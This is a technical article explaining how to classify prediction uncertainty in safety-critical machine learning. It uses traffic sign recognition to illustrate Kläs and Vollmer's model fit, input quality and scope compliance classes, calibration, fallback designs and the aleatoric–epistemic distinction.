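# Classifying uncertainty in safety-critical machine learning applications

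## Why an overall error rate is not enough for a safety decision

A data-driven component is a system component whose behaviour an algorithm has learned from data, such as a neural network that recognises traffic signs in images from a car's camera. Such components make mistakes, and nobody can list in advance the inputs that will cause them. If a mistake could injure someone, the surrounding system needs an estimate of how likely the current output is to be wrong. Engineers call this probability prediction uncertainty. For a numerical output, such as a distance, "wrong" means outside a stated range of accuracy. If 4% of a recogniser's stop-sign reports are wrong under the current conditions, the prediction uncertainty of such a report is 4%. Confidence is the probability that the output is correct, here 96%.

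*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) describes a classification that Kläs and Vollmer proposed that year for engineers who have to deal with uncertainty in machine learning applications. It sorts the uncertainty by source into model fit, input quality and scope compliance. The first reason for sorting it is that the figure developers usually report, the error rate on a test set, is not enough for a safety decision.

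### A recogniser with 0.54% errors

Kläs and Vollmer use the example of a traffic sign recogniser with an error rate of 0.54%. The number comes from *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012), which averaged the outputs of 25 neural networks and tested the combination on a public collection of German sign photographs in 43 classes. The combination misclassified 68 of 12,569 test images. People made about twice as many errors on the same task.

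*Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (Haloi, 2015) broke this record with 99.81% accuracy on the same benchmark, an error rate of 0.19%. Newer tests are harder. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on 454 sign categories from around the world, and the best model classified 95.3% of the test images correctly. Models adapted on data without any German images had between 90% and 95% accuracy on the German benchmark. An error rate therefore depends on the model, its training data and the test set.

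An error rate of 0.54% means about one wrong image in 185, but we can't infer from it how often a car would drive past a stop sign. The rate is an average over all 43 classes, so the rate for stop signs alone could be higher or lower. It counts single photographs, whereas a moving car sees the same sign in many frames. It also averages over the weather and light in which the photographs were taken.

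An invented example makes the last point concrete. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images, a tenth of them foggy, and the recogniser gets 54 wrong:

| Invented test set | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| Foggy | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% |
| All | 10,000 | 54 | 0.54% |

The overall rate is a weighted average of the other two:

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3.6% = 0.54%

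The average error rate of 0.54% understates the risk for a stop sign in fog by a factor of almost seven and overstates it for one in clear weather by a factor of 2.7. The average also depends on the share of foggy images in the test set, which may differ from the share on the road. In a November week when half the images are foggy, the same recogniser would get 1.9% of them wrong. If the testers had gone out only on clear days, they would have reported an error rate of 0.2% and known nothing about the error rate in fog.

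Temel and AlRegib (2018), in *Traffic Signs in the Wild*, pointed out that existing traffic-sign test sets contained few difficult conditions, which made it hard to estimate performance on real roads from them. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested sign recognition on continuous video, using a computer small enough to fit in a car. Three existing recognisers scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on a standard detection measure with video than with still images. The team's own system classified 75% of signs correctly in dense city traffic, 69% in rain, 62% on unlit rural roads and 37% where the signs looked unfamiliar. Each condition was tested on only one video, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but a single average would hide how much accuracy varied between conditions.

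Intuition is a poor guide to which conditions cause the most errors. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the detection system missed 0.72% of signs in fog and 0.52% in clear weather, a much smaller gap than in the invented table. The miss rates in moderate rain (0.34%) and heavy snow (0.27%) were lower than in clear weather. The paper attributes this to cars slowing down in bad weather, which gives the system more frames of each sign.

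Fog also covers a range of conditions. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) reports experiments with synthetic fog of several densities. At the highest density, recall (the share of objects that the system finds) was 0.076, and training specifically for that density raised it only to 0.232. A figure of 3.6% for "fog" would therefore also be an average, covering both thin mist and fog so dense that the camera captures almost nothing.

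### Accepting an output or falling back

One option is to keep data-driven components out of safety functions. The recogniser could then show the driver a speed limit, but the car could not use its output to decide whether to cross an intersection. The alternative is to surround the component with conventional software that decides whether to rely on each output. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues call this arrangement a safety envelope in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*.

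For each sign, the surrounding system compares the uncertainty of the output with a limit set by its designers. If the uncertainty is below the limit, the system acts on the output. If it is above, the system either switches to a fallback behaviour that is safe even when the output is wrong or consults a second source of information. At an intersection, the car might slow down to gain time for more images, or it might use its satellite position to check a map for a stop sign there.

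This design tolerates wrong outputs from the recogniser, provided that they have high uncertainty. Henne and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a static object. If the network does so with high confidence, the result can be a collision, whereas low confidence can trigger the fallback and prevent one.

With a single error rate for all outputs, the system can only accept them all or reject them all. If the limit is 1% and the system attaches an error rate of 0.54% to every output in the invented test set, every output passes and the car acts on all 54 errors. If the designers tighten the limit to 0.5%, every output fails and the car never uses its recogniser. If the system instead attaches 0.2% to clear images and 3.6% to foggy ones, with the limit back at 1%, it accepts the 9,000 clear outputs, 18 of them wrong, and falls back on the 1,000 foggy ones. This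 keeps 36 errors out of the car's decisions but also discards 964 correct outputs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the risks of the fallback, since slowing down does little harm on an empty road but can be dangerous in dense traffic.

An uncertainty value for each image, rather than for each kind of weather, can allow a system to reject far fewer correctly classified images for each error it avoids. Cireşan and colleagues found that the images their networks misclassified usually had low confidence. Rejecting the 1% of images with the lowest confidence (below 0.51), about 126 images, removed roughly 38 of the 68 errors and cut the error rate from 0.54% to 0.24%. Getting down to a single error required rejecting 6.67% of the images, about 840, of which some 770 had been classified correctly.

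These results are encouraging because low confidence picked out the errors well on that benchmark. However, the thresholds and the error rates come from the same test images, so the results do not establish how a threshold of 0.94 would perform on a foggy road if an engineer had fixed it beforehand.

### When a confidence value deserves trust

The accept-or-fall-back design relies on the uncertainty value, rather than the output, for safety. If that value is too low, the system accepts an output it should have rejected, and no later step will detect the error.

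Designers want calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of correct outputs. When a calibrated recogniser assigns 96% confidence to a set of outputs, about 96% of them are correct. Miscalibration is dangerous when the recogniser is overconfident. Suppose the invented recogniser assigned 99.5% confidence to its foggy outputs, of which 96.4% are correct. Its stated uncertainty would be 0.5%, below the 1% limit, so all 36 foggy errors would pass.

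Neural networks for classification already produce numbers that look like confidence values. Their last step, the softmax function, converts raw class scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Henne and colleagues warn that the largest of these values often overstates the probability that the output is right, especially in deeper networks.

Kläs points out that an engineer can check a single classification against the truth, but not a single uncertainty estimate. If the recogniser reports 3.6% uncertainty and then reads the sign correctly, the estimate may have been right or badly wrong. The only way to test the estimates is to collect many outputs with similar reported uncertainty and count the errors among them. The choice of data for this count also matters, because estimates derived from the development data may fit those data too closely and be overconfident on new inputs,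 as Kläs cautions.

Calibration is not enough either. In the invented example, a system that attaches an uncertainty of 0.54% to every output is perfectly calibrated over the 10,000 test images, since exactly 0.54% of its outputs are wrong. But this is the useless system described earlier, because it gives risky and safe inputs the same value. Uncertainty values have to match the observed error frequencies and also separate risky inputs from safe ones.

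The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating what may be a failure of this kind on public roads. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) covers Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-based driver assistance system, which relies on the driver as its fallback. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog or airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect that its view had deteriorated or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. These concerns come from an open investigation, and the agency had not found a defect at that point.

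NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla for information that an overall success rate would not provide. It requests the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects, separately for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how the system recognises an obscured view, giving confidence scores and the monitoring of sensor status as examples.

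### Randomness, ignorance and the limits of a test

Writers on machine learning often divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* gives the example of medical experts who may disagree about where healthy tissue ends and diseased tissue begins in the same image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A sign recogniser whose training data included only a few snow-covered signs will be unreliable on them, and more photographs of such signs would help.

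Both kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. Some of the 36 foggy errors in the invented test set might have occurred because fog hid the sign from any observer, and others because the training data had too few foggy images. The 3.6% error rate does not show how many errors had each cause.

Each error rate also holds only for a certain range of situations. The application scope is the defined set of situations in which the component is meant to work. Kläs gives the example of all valid traffic signs erected in Germany, as passenger cars perceived them in 2016. If the test images represent that scope, the engineer can state an error rate for it with a known degree of statistical confidence. Neither the 0.2% nor the 3.6% would be valid for American roads, even in clear weather.

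### What the older safety standards assumed

The classical standards for functional safety are IEC 61508, for electronic systems in general, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles. Both were written for designed software, in which a developer decides what the program should do and writes it down. A reviewer can then compare a brake controller's code with its specification, line by line if necessary.

That procedure does not work for a sign recogniser. No one can specify in terms of pixels what a stop sign looks like at every distance and in every density of fog, which is why the task is learned from examples. Kläs notes that engineers can specify the expected behaviour of such a component only in part, and that its internal structure rarely follows human intuition, so a reviewer learns little from reading it. Henne and colleagues judged formal verification by mathematical proof intractable for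 the large networks that perception requires. The older standards therefore gave engineers no workable method for showing how far, and under which conditions, they could rely on a learned component.

The gap becomes a practical problem when a manufacturer has to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the sign recogniser, the manufacturer might claim that the car will fail to stop at a stop sign less often than some agreed rate in every kind of weather the application scope includes. Supporting that claim would require error rates for each kind of weather, a check that the stated uncertainties match the observed errors, and tests of the fallback. The benchmark's 0.54% error rate would support only a claim about the average photograph in the test set.

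## Sorting uncertainty by source: model fit, input quality and scope compliance

The benchmark's 0.54% error rate is a poor guide to performance on a foggy road, with a dirty camera lens or in France. The reason and the remedy differ in each case. Kläs and Vollmer designed their classification, published in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning Applications* (2018), to separate these reasons. They went through the steps of developing a data-driven component and grouped the sources of uncertainty that arise.

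### Where the classes arise in development

Most teams follow some version of CRISP-DM, a standard process for data projects. For a traffic sign recogniser, the team first defines the application scope, for example all driving conditions a passenger car can meet on public roads in Germany. It then collects raw data, perhaps by sending cars with cameras around the country for several months. It cleans the data by removing images that are very dark, blurred or full of glare, and evens out the contrast of the rest. The team trains the model on part of the cleaned data and holds back another part for testing. If the test error rate is low enough, the team deploys the model and states that rate as the model's uncertainty.

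These steps leave three kinds of uncertainty. A model trained on a limited number of examples only approximates how images relate to signs, and the error found in testing is model fit uncertainty. Cleaning removes poor images, but the camera still produces them after deployment, which creates input quality uncertainty. Scope compliance uncertainty arises because the car may go beyond the limits in time and place that scope definition and data collection set.

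### Model fit

Model fit uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains on good-quality inputs from the intended scope. How well a model approximates the true relationship depends on its number of parameters, its input variables and the number of training examples. Developers measure this uncertainty with the ordinary error rate on cleaned test data.

That measurement assumes that the test data represent the conditions of use and are of uniformly high quality. In the stop-sign example in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) ask for a test set of perfect quality with a representative sample of stop signs from German public streets. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), which applies the three classes to a medical model, equates error rate with model fit uncertainty, which is harmless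 only if the test data meet both conditions.

Part of the 0.54% error rate that a combination of 25 networks had on the traffic sign benchmark came from input quality and labelling. In *Man vs. Computer* (2012), Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, who created the benchmark, examined the images the networks had misclassified. A single right-of-way sign, a yellow diamond, accounted for more than 15% of the errors. The networks misread about half of its images, the ones so overexposed that the yellow had mostly disappeared. Reflections and graffiti hid parts of a few other signs, and two images were off-centre because of inaccurate annotation. The networks would probably have had a lower error rate on cleaned images.

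Developers reduce model fit uncertainty through ordinary model development. Kläs divides the error on new data into bias, variance and irreducible error, which is the same for every model. Bias comes from using a model that is too simple for the task, and a more complex model reduces it. Variance comes from depending on one particular sample of training data, and more data reduce it. Greater complexity also increases variance, so developers look for a balance between the two.

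### Input quality

Input quality uncertainty is the additional uncertainty that arises when the current input is lower in quality than the cleaned data. The 2018 paper calls it data quality. It is the difference between two error rates. In the invented test set, fog added 3.4 percentage points to the clear-weather error rate of 0.2%.

Input quality depends on more than the weather. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) covers nine quality problems for a sign recogniser: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, motion blur, dirt on the lens, condensation on the lens and dirt on the sign itself. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021) points out that sensors also degrade through long use. A car's input quality can therefore decline over the years even if roads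 and signs stay the same.

An ordinary test on cleaned data does not show these effects. The team needs extra tests to find how much each problem raises the error rate, and after deployment it has to measure the quality of every input to know which adjustment applies. The recogniser may be of little help in measuring quality. Kläs explains that training tends to discard information such as an image's low resolution because it does not help a model identify the sign, even though it would help estimate the risk of an error.

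Poor images are also rare in a representative sample and hard to collect. Groß and colleagues added their nine problems artificially to photographs of German signs. For the test images, they drew the combinations at random from 2.7 million realistic settings they had generated from historical weather data and a street map. Collections of real images need checking too. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) examined GLARE, a set of 2,157 images for sign recognition in sun glare, and found that the glare was mostly in the sky, not on the signs. An error rate measured on such images could badly understate the effect of glare that hides a sign.

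### Scope compliance

Scope compliance uncertainty is the likelihood that the model is currently being used outside the conditions for which the team built and tested it. It can arise in two ways. The car may leave the intended scope, for example by entering a country that does not follow the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, the treaty that standardises road signs internationally. Or the data may not represent the scope. If the team collected images only between May and October, they probably include no snow-covered signs, although German winters are part of the scope.

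To detect when a car leaves the scope, Kläs and Vollmer recommend monitoring characteristics such as location, speed, temperature, date and time of day, and comparing them with the limits of the scope. To find gaps in the data, the team records the same characteristics for every raw image and compares their distribution with the one it expects in the scope. For limits that nobody thought of at design time, Kläs suggests novelty detection, which looks for inputs unlike the known data.

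Kläs and Vollmer mention the benchmark as a possible data source for their example scope, all driving conditions in Germany, but it covers only part of that scope. Stallkamp and colleagues recorded their roughly ten hours of video in daytime, in March, October and November 2010. They also dropped every sign type with fewer than nine suitable signs, which reduced 70 types to 43. A recogniser trained and tested only on this benchmark has no test results for night driving and cannot name the other 27 types.

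The definition of this class has also changed between publications. In his overview, Kläs defines scope compliance as the likelihood that an input lies within the intended scope. A snow-covered German sign lies within that scope, so it poses no scope problem under this definition. Kläs and colleagues later treated representativeness as a quality of the test data. The 2018 definition is safer to work with because the team then looks for the missing images under the same heading as a border crossing, and neither situation has a measured error rate.

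### Why the classes are stacked

Kläs and Vollmer draw the classes as layers of an onion, with model fit at the core, input quality around it and scope compliance on the outside. Each outer layer deals with an assumption that the layers inside it depend on. The invented recogniser's 0.2% error rate applies only to clear images. For a foggy image, the engineer adds 3.4 percentage points and gets 3.6%. Both figures are valid only in Germany, so neither applies if the car has crossed into France.

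Model fit and input quality uncertainty are probabilities of a wrong output, whereas scope compliance uncertainty is the probability that those two probabilities don't apply. The outcome in that case is unknown, and Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every output outside the scope fails.

This can make improvements to the model almost irrelevant. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the car is outside the scope, and the model fit uncertainty is 0.2%. The worst-case uncertainty on a clear image is then about 1.2%. Halving the model's error rate would reduce it only to about 1.1%. A better check of the car's position would reduce it more.

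### A procedure for sorting cases

Kläs and Vollmer did not write a sorting procedure, but one follows from their definitions. It starts at the outermost layer:

1. Is the input inside the intended application scope? If not, the case belongs to scope compliance.
2. Did the test data represent this part of the scope? "Test data" includes any extra tests with poor images. If not, the case also belongs to scope compliance.
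3. Is the measured quality of the input below that of the cleaned data? If so, the case belongs to input quality.
4. If none of this applies, the case belongs to model fit.

The order of the questions matters because an engineer who asked about image quality before scope would classify a snow-covered sign as an input-quality problem, then look for the right adjustment in test results that contain no snow.

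The following table assumes that the scope is all valid signs on public roads in Germany in any weather, that the team collected its data between May and October, and that it ran extra tests with dirty lenses and fog.

| Case | Deciding fact | Class | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | Quality below the cleaned data | Input quality | Detect the dirt and raise the uncertainty |
| Fog | Quality below the cleaned data | Input quality | Measure visibility and raise the uncertainty |
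| Snow-covered sign | Missing from the test data | Scope compliance | Collect and test winter images |
| French sign | Outside the scope | Scope compliance | Check the car's position |
| Sign introduced after training | Missing from the test data | Scope compliance | Collect new images, retrain and retest |
| Faded sign that could read 30 or 80, in a sharp image | None of the first three questions applies | Model fit | Consult a map |
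| Wrong label in the test set | Concerns the test, not the input | No good fit | Check the labels |
| Deliberately altered sign | Depends on the alteration | No good fit | Analyse attacks separately |

The gap in snow data is hard to fill. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) mentions a collection of traffic scenes recorded entirely in winter, but the scenes are from Russia, so a team that relied on them would get snow images with foreign signs.

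A French stop sign is outside the scope because no test supports an error rate for it, even though it may look much like a German one and the recogniser may well read it correctly. The Austrian-German comparison found no earlier systematic study of how well machines read different countries' sign designs, so an engineer has little basis for assuming that similar designs have similar error rates.

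The wording of the scope determines whether a new traffic sign falls inside it. Kläs reports that Germany introduced, changed or abolished more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. If the scope covers only the signs valid in 2016, a sign introduced in 2017 is outside it. If the scope covers all valid German signs, the new sign is inside it but missing from the test data. The class of uncertainty is the same in both cases, but in the second the manufacturer has promised to handle the sign and has to update the recogniser.

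The uncertainty about the faded sign is classed as model fit by default, but the name is misleading here. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe model fit uncertainty as something developers reduce by improving the model. No model can recover a digit that the sun has bleached away, so this part of the uncertainty is irreducible error, and a recogniser can at best report the ambiguity.

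Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, offer a way to test whether it does. They had at least 11 people label each object and recorded how many chose each class, instead of keeping a single answer. If six people read the faded sign as 30 and five as 80, a recogniser that assigns 99% to 30 is overconfident. The case moves to the input quality category if the team can measure fading and tests its effect, much as Groß and colleagues did with dirt on the sign.

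### How fog changes class

Fog counts as input quality in the table only because of the assumptions above it. If the manufacturer instead limits the scope to visibility above 100 metres, dense fog is a matter of scope compliance, and the right response is to fall back rather than adjust an error rate. If the scope includes fog but the team removed every foggy image during cleaning and never tested any separately, fog is a gap in the test data and also belongs to scope compliance. If a team regards light mist as normal and keeps such images in its cleaned data, a sign misread in light mist is a matter of model fit.

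Distance works the same way in the pedestrian detector that Gerber and colleagues studied. Their scope covered pedestrians up to 25 metres from the vehicle. Within that range, distance affects the uncertainty estimate. A pedestrian at 26 metres is outside the scope, even though the image is hardly worse than at 24 metres.

Two teams can sort the same foggy image differently and both be right. Each team therefore has to write down its scope, the quality level of its cleaned data and the conditions it has tested before it starts sorting. A reviewer can't check the result without these descriptions.

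### Wrong labels and altered signs

A wrong test label is a measurement error. If the recogniser correctly reads a stop sign that was labelled "yield", the test counts an error that did not happen. The image may be sharp and well within the scope, so the procedure would assign the case to model fit, and the developers might try to fix a model that was right. A wrong label can also hide a real error, when the recogniser makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the label.

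Such mistakes are common enough to matter when error rates are low. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four widely used image collections and found that between 0.1% and 2.6% of the original labels gave the wrong class, with the highest rate in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. Even 0.1% is almost a fifth of a measured error rate of 0.54%. Unlabelled objects were far more common, partly because the team also labelled areas that the original annotators had deliberately ignored. Correcting the labels changed the models' scores but left their ranking largely intact, so label errors matter less for choosing between models than for safety decisions, which depend on the score itself.

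Kläs and colleagues add the probability of a wrong label to the estimated failure rate as a separate term. To be cautious, they assume that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure.

Deliberately altered signs are hard to sort by source of uncertainty for a different reason. The attacks in *DARTS* (2018) start either from real traffic signs or from logos and blank signs that belong to none of the recogniser's classes, so they fall on both sides of the scope boundary. An engineer could assign each attack to one source, but this would achieve little. The classification relies on how often errors occurred in past data, and an attacker can choose a rare pattern because the recogniser gets it wrong, then make it common by printing it on stickers.

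### How cleaning makes the error rate look better

Cleaning data is legitimate, and the definition of model fit depends on it. It becomes a problem when a team presents the error rate on cleaned data as the error rate on the road.

The invented test set has 54 errors in 10,000 images. If the team discards the 500 foggiest images as unusable, and these contain 30 of the errors, the remaining 9,500 images have 24 errors, an error rate of 0.25%. The recogniser has not improved, and a car driven in the original mix of weather will still get 0.54% of signs wrong.

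The rejection experiment by Cireşan and colleagues suggests that removing just a few images can lower the reported error rate. If they had discarded the 126 or so images with the lowest confidence as poor data before testing, readers would have seen an error rate of 0.24% and no other figure. A person cleaning the data by eye would choose different images, but would probably also remove many of the difficult ones.

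Removal rules unrelated to image quality can also distort the result. Stallkamp and colleagues discarded every sign with fewer than 30 images. At 25 frames per second, that excludes signs that the camera captured for less than 1.2 seconds, so the benchmark error rate does not measure performance on signs that a car passes very quickly. Together with the removal of rare types, this rule reduced 2,416 signs to 1,728.

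A team can avoid the problem by keeping the discarded images as a second test set and reporting how many it removed and why. It can also build the cleaning rule into the car. If the car detects the 500 foggiest images and uses a fallback for them, 0.25% is the correct error rate for the outputs it accepts, but it then needs the fallback for one sign in 20.

### Are the classes "clearly separated and measurable"?

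Kläs and Vollmer describe their classes as "clearly separated and measurable". Gerber and colleagues likewise write that engineers can use the model to separate the three kinds of uncertainty mathematically.

This is true for error rates once the scope and the quality level of the cleaned data are fixed. The invented recogniser made 36 errors on the 1,000 foggy images, but would have made two at its clear-weather error rate. The engineer can therefore attribute two errors to model fit and 34 to fog, provided that the clear and foggy images show a similar mix of signs at similar distances. But nobody can identify the two images that the recogniser would have misread anyway, so single errors cannot be separated by source in this way.

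The class of an error also does not always identify the remedy, because the effect of a quality problem depends on the model as well as the image. The sorting procedure classes the overexposed right-of-way sign as an input quality case if the cleaned data contain only well-exposed images. Yet Stallkamp and colleagues note that people find this sign easy because of its shape, so the image still held enough information and a better model could have used it. Later models did improve on the same test images. The benchmark's results list, kept by the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, includes a network with 99.71% accuracy, although the list does not show which errors disappeared.

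The claim that the classes can be measured is strongest for model fit, where counting errors on clean, representative data is enough. It is reasonable for input quality if the team anticipated the quality problem, can measure it in the car and has tested its effect. It is weakest for scope compliance. Kläs and colleagues concede that statistics alone usually cannot give the probability that the model is being used outside its scope, and that experts have to estimate it from sources such as records of where vehicles have been.

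A team can't determine what share of out-of-scope inputs a detector for unfamiliar inputs would catch, because it has no representative sample of everything outside the scope. If the model is intended for use in Germany, the team can use German data to measure how often the detector raises a false alarm there. Kläs and colleagues recommend these detectors as a last line of defence but consider it questionable to use them in a quantitative safety argument. A simple position check is easier to quantify, since a team can estimate how often cars leave Germany and how reliably satellite positioning detects it.

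### Model fit as a lower bound

Kläs and Vollmer also write that the average uncertainty from model fit approximates a lower bound on the remaining uncertainty. The reasoning is that poor images and unfamiliar conditions can only add errors. This is usually true of averages, but there are exceptions, such as the detection system that missed fewer signs in heavy snow than in clear weather. The measured value is also only an estimate. With 18 errors in 9,000 clear images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12% to 0.32%.

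The average error rate is not a lower bound on the uncertainty for a single input. In the results of Stallkamp and colleagues, the combination of networks misclassified 0.93% of danger signs but only 0.07% of prohibition signs other than speed limits. The second rate is about one eighth of the 0.54% average, the supposed minimum. Even if light rain added some uncertainty, the total for such a prohibition sign could stay well below that average.

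Treating the average error rate as the minimum uncertainty for every output makes the component much less useful. Groß and colleagues combined successive images of the same sign by majority vote and had an average error rate of 5.57%. Their test images included all nine quality problems, so this average reflects input quality as well as model fit. But for 65.9% of the cases, they could state with 99.9% confidence that the uncertainty was no higher than 0.72%. With an uncertainty limit of 1%, a car could have acted on all of these outputs, whereas a minimum of 5.57% would have made it use its fallback every time.

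## Choosing between this scheme and other classifications

Kläs and Vollmer's three classes are one of several ways to divide prediction uncertainty, and the right choice depends on the decision an engineer has to make. The main alternative, the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, is meant to show whether more data would help. Other classifications help engineers look for unanticipated hazards or trace an error to a stage of development.

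### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) points out that the distinction between randomness and lack of knowledge may not matter to someone who must decide immediately. It becomes useful when the decision can wait or when more information is available. A car that must accept or reject an output within a fraction of a second mainly needs the total uncertainty, whereas a developer planning data collection needs to know how much of that uncertainty more data could remove.

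*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty more strictly, as Var(Y|x), the variance of the true outcome Y among all cases with the same input x. All remaining uncertainty is epistemic.

Under this definition, the type of uncertainty depends on what the engineer measures. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a fair die, whose result is random if nobody measures anything about the throw. If someone could measure the starting position and every rotation, the result would be predictable and the aleatoric uncertainty would disappear.

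The same is true of the faded sign that could read 30 or 80. The uncertainty is aleatoric as long as the recogniser has only the image, but the ambiguity can disappear if the developers add the car's position on a map as an input. However, a model with more inputs is harder to fit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that additional inputs generally reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty until the developers have collected more data.

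### Why the practice classes do not match these two types

Kläs and Vollmer considered the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too blurred for practical measurement. Their own classes cut across it, and each of the three can contain both types:

| Case | Practice class | Main type of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Faded sign that could read 30 or 80 | Model fit | Aleatoric |
| Sharp image of a rare sign with few training examples | Model fit | Epistemic |
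| Fog so dense that it hides the sign | Input quality | Aleatoric |
| Thin fog that a person can see through, but with few foggy training images | Input quality | Epistemic |
| Snow-covered sign, still recognisable by its shape, with no winter data | Scope compliance | Epistemic |
| Sign completely buried in snow, with no winter data | Scope compliance | Both |

The table assumes that the camera image is the only input. Model fit is the clearest mixed class, because it includes both the irreducible error and the variance that Kläs says more training data can reduce.

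A developer therefore can't tell from the practice classes whether more data would help. In the invented test set, 34 of the foggy errors came from poor input quality. Suppose fog hid the sign in 25 of these, and the other nine occurred because the training data had too few foggy images. More foggy training images could then remove at most nine of the errors. For the other 25, the car would need another source of information, such as a map.

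A team can estimate this split by adding foggy training images in steps and noting where the error rate levels off. A different type of model may still avoid some of the remaining errors.

Classifying uncertainty as epistemic is also not enough to decide how to respond to it. For example, a rare German sign, a snow-covered sign and a French sign can all cause epistemic uncertainty, but each requires a different response.

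### Can software separate the two types?

To use the distinction while driving, the car would need separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for each image. A common method compares the outputs of several versions of a network. It uses entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. Between two possible signs, a 50:50 split has an entropy of one bit, and complete certainty has an entropy of zero. The method divides the total as follows:

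entropy of the average output = average entropy of the individual outputs + disagreement between the versions

The networks' average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and their disagreement (the mutual information) estimates epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both assign 50% to 30 and 50% to 80, the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it counts as aleatoric. If one network is certain of 30 and the other of 80, the average prediction is still 50:50 and the total is still one bit, but all of it counts as epistemic.

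Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *ValUES*, tested whether such estimates measure what theory says they should. They studied segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to each pixel of an image. They used three sources of data and made sure that each contained both types of uncertainty:

| Data | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial spheres and cubes | Blurred borders and three simulated annotators | Changes in colour, shape and position |
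| Lung nodules in CT scans | Disagreement among four annotators | Nodules with a different texture, or malignant instead of benign ones |
| Street scenes | Labels of five classes switched at random with a probability of one third | Training on video game images and testing on real photographs |

For aleatoric uncertainty, the team measured how closely each map of estimated uncertainty matched a map of the annotators' disagreement. For epistemic uncertainty, it measured how well the estimates distinguished images of the new kind from familiar ones. For the separation to succeed, each estimate had to do well on its own task and poorly on the other. The team repeated the tests with five kinds of prediction model, including an ensemble of five networks.

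The aleatoric estimates captured ambiguity much better than the epistemic ones on the artificial shapes, but had no evident advantage on the lung scans. They were generally better on the street scenes, though their scores varied greatly between prediction models. The epistemic estimates were the best at detecting unfamiliar images in all the data, but their lead depended on how ambiguous the familiar images were.

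The lung scans deserve the most weight on the aleatoric question because their ambiguity came from real disagreement between annotators, whereas the team created the ambiguity in the other data. Kahl and colleagues conclude that developers of a new method should provide evidence that it separates the two types of uncertainty and that the separation is useful.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Several newer papers report that aleatoric and epistemic estimates often rise and fall together. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation between them reached 91% for one model. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, describes estimates that are almost perfectly correlated. It also cites results in which the two kinds of estimate were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar data and at predicting annotator disagreement.

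Some correlation between the two types of uncertainty is to be expected. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse signals, points out that very noisy examples are also less well represented in training data, so both types are high for them. A moderate correlation therefore does not prove that a method has failed.

Newer methods are designed to reduce the correlation. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation among three methods on three regression datasets, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. But low correlation is weak evidence, since two random number generators would also produce uncorrelated values.

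*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) provides better evidence. It estimates the two types with separate parts of the model, one trained to predict reducible error and the other to predict label ambiguity. On five benchmarks, the correlation between the two estimates fell substantially without a loss of predictive performance. The aleatoric estimates followed label ambiguity, while the epistemic estimates responded more to prediction errors and the amount of data.

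Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took real input data but generated the outcomes from known random processes, so they could calculate the true uncertainty and compare it with the estimates of 17 methods on 13 datasets.

They define epistemic uncertainty as the expected extra loss that a model incurs because its developers don't know the true relationship. For numerical predictions with squared error, it has two parts:

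epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible true values + (their mean − prediction)²

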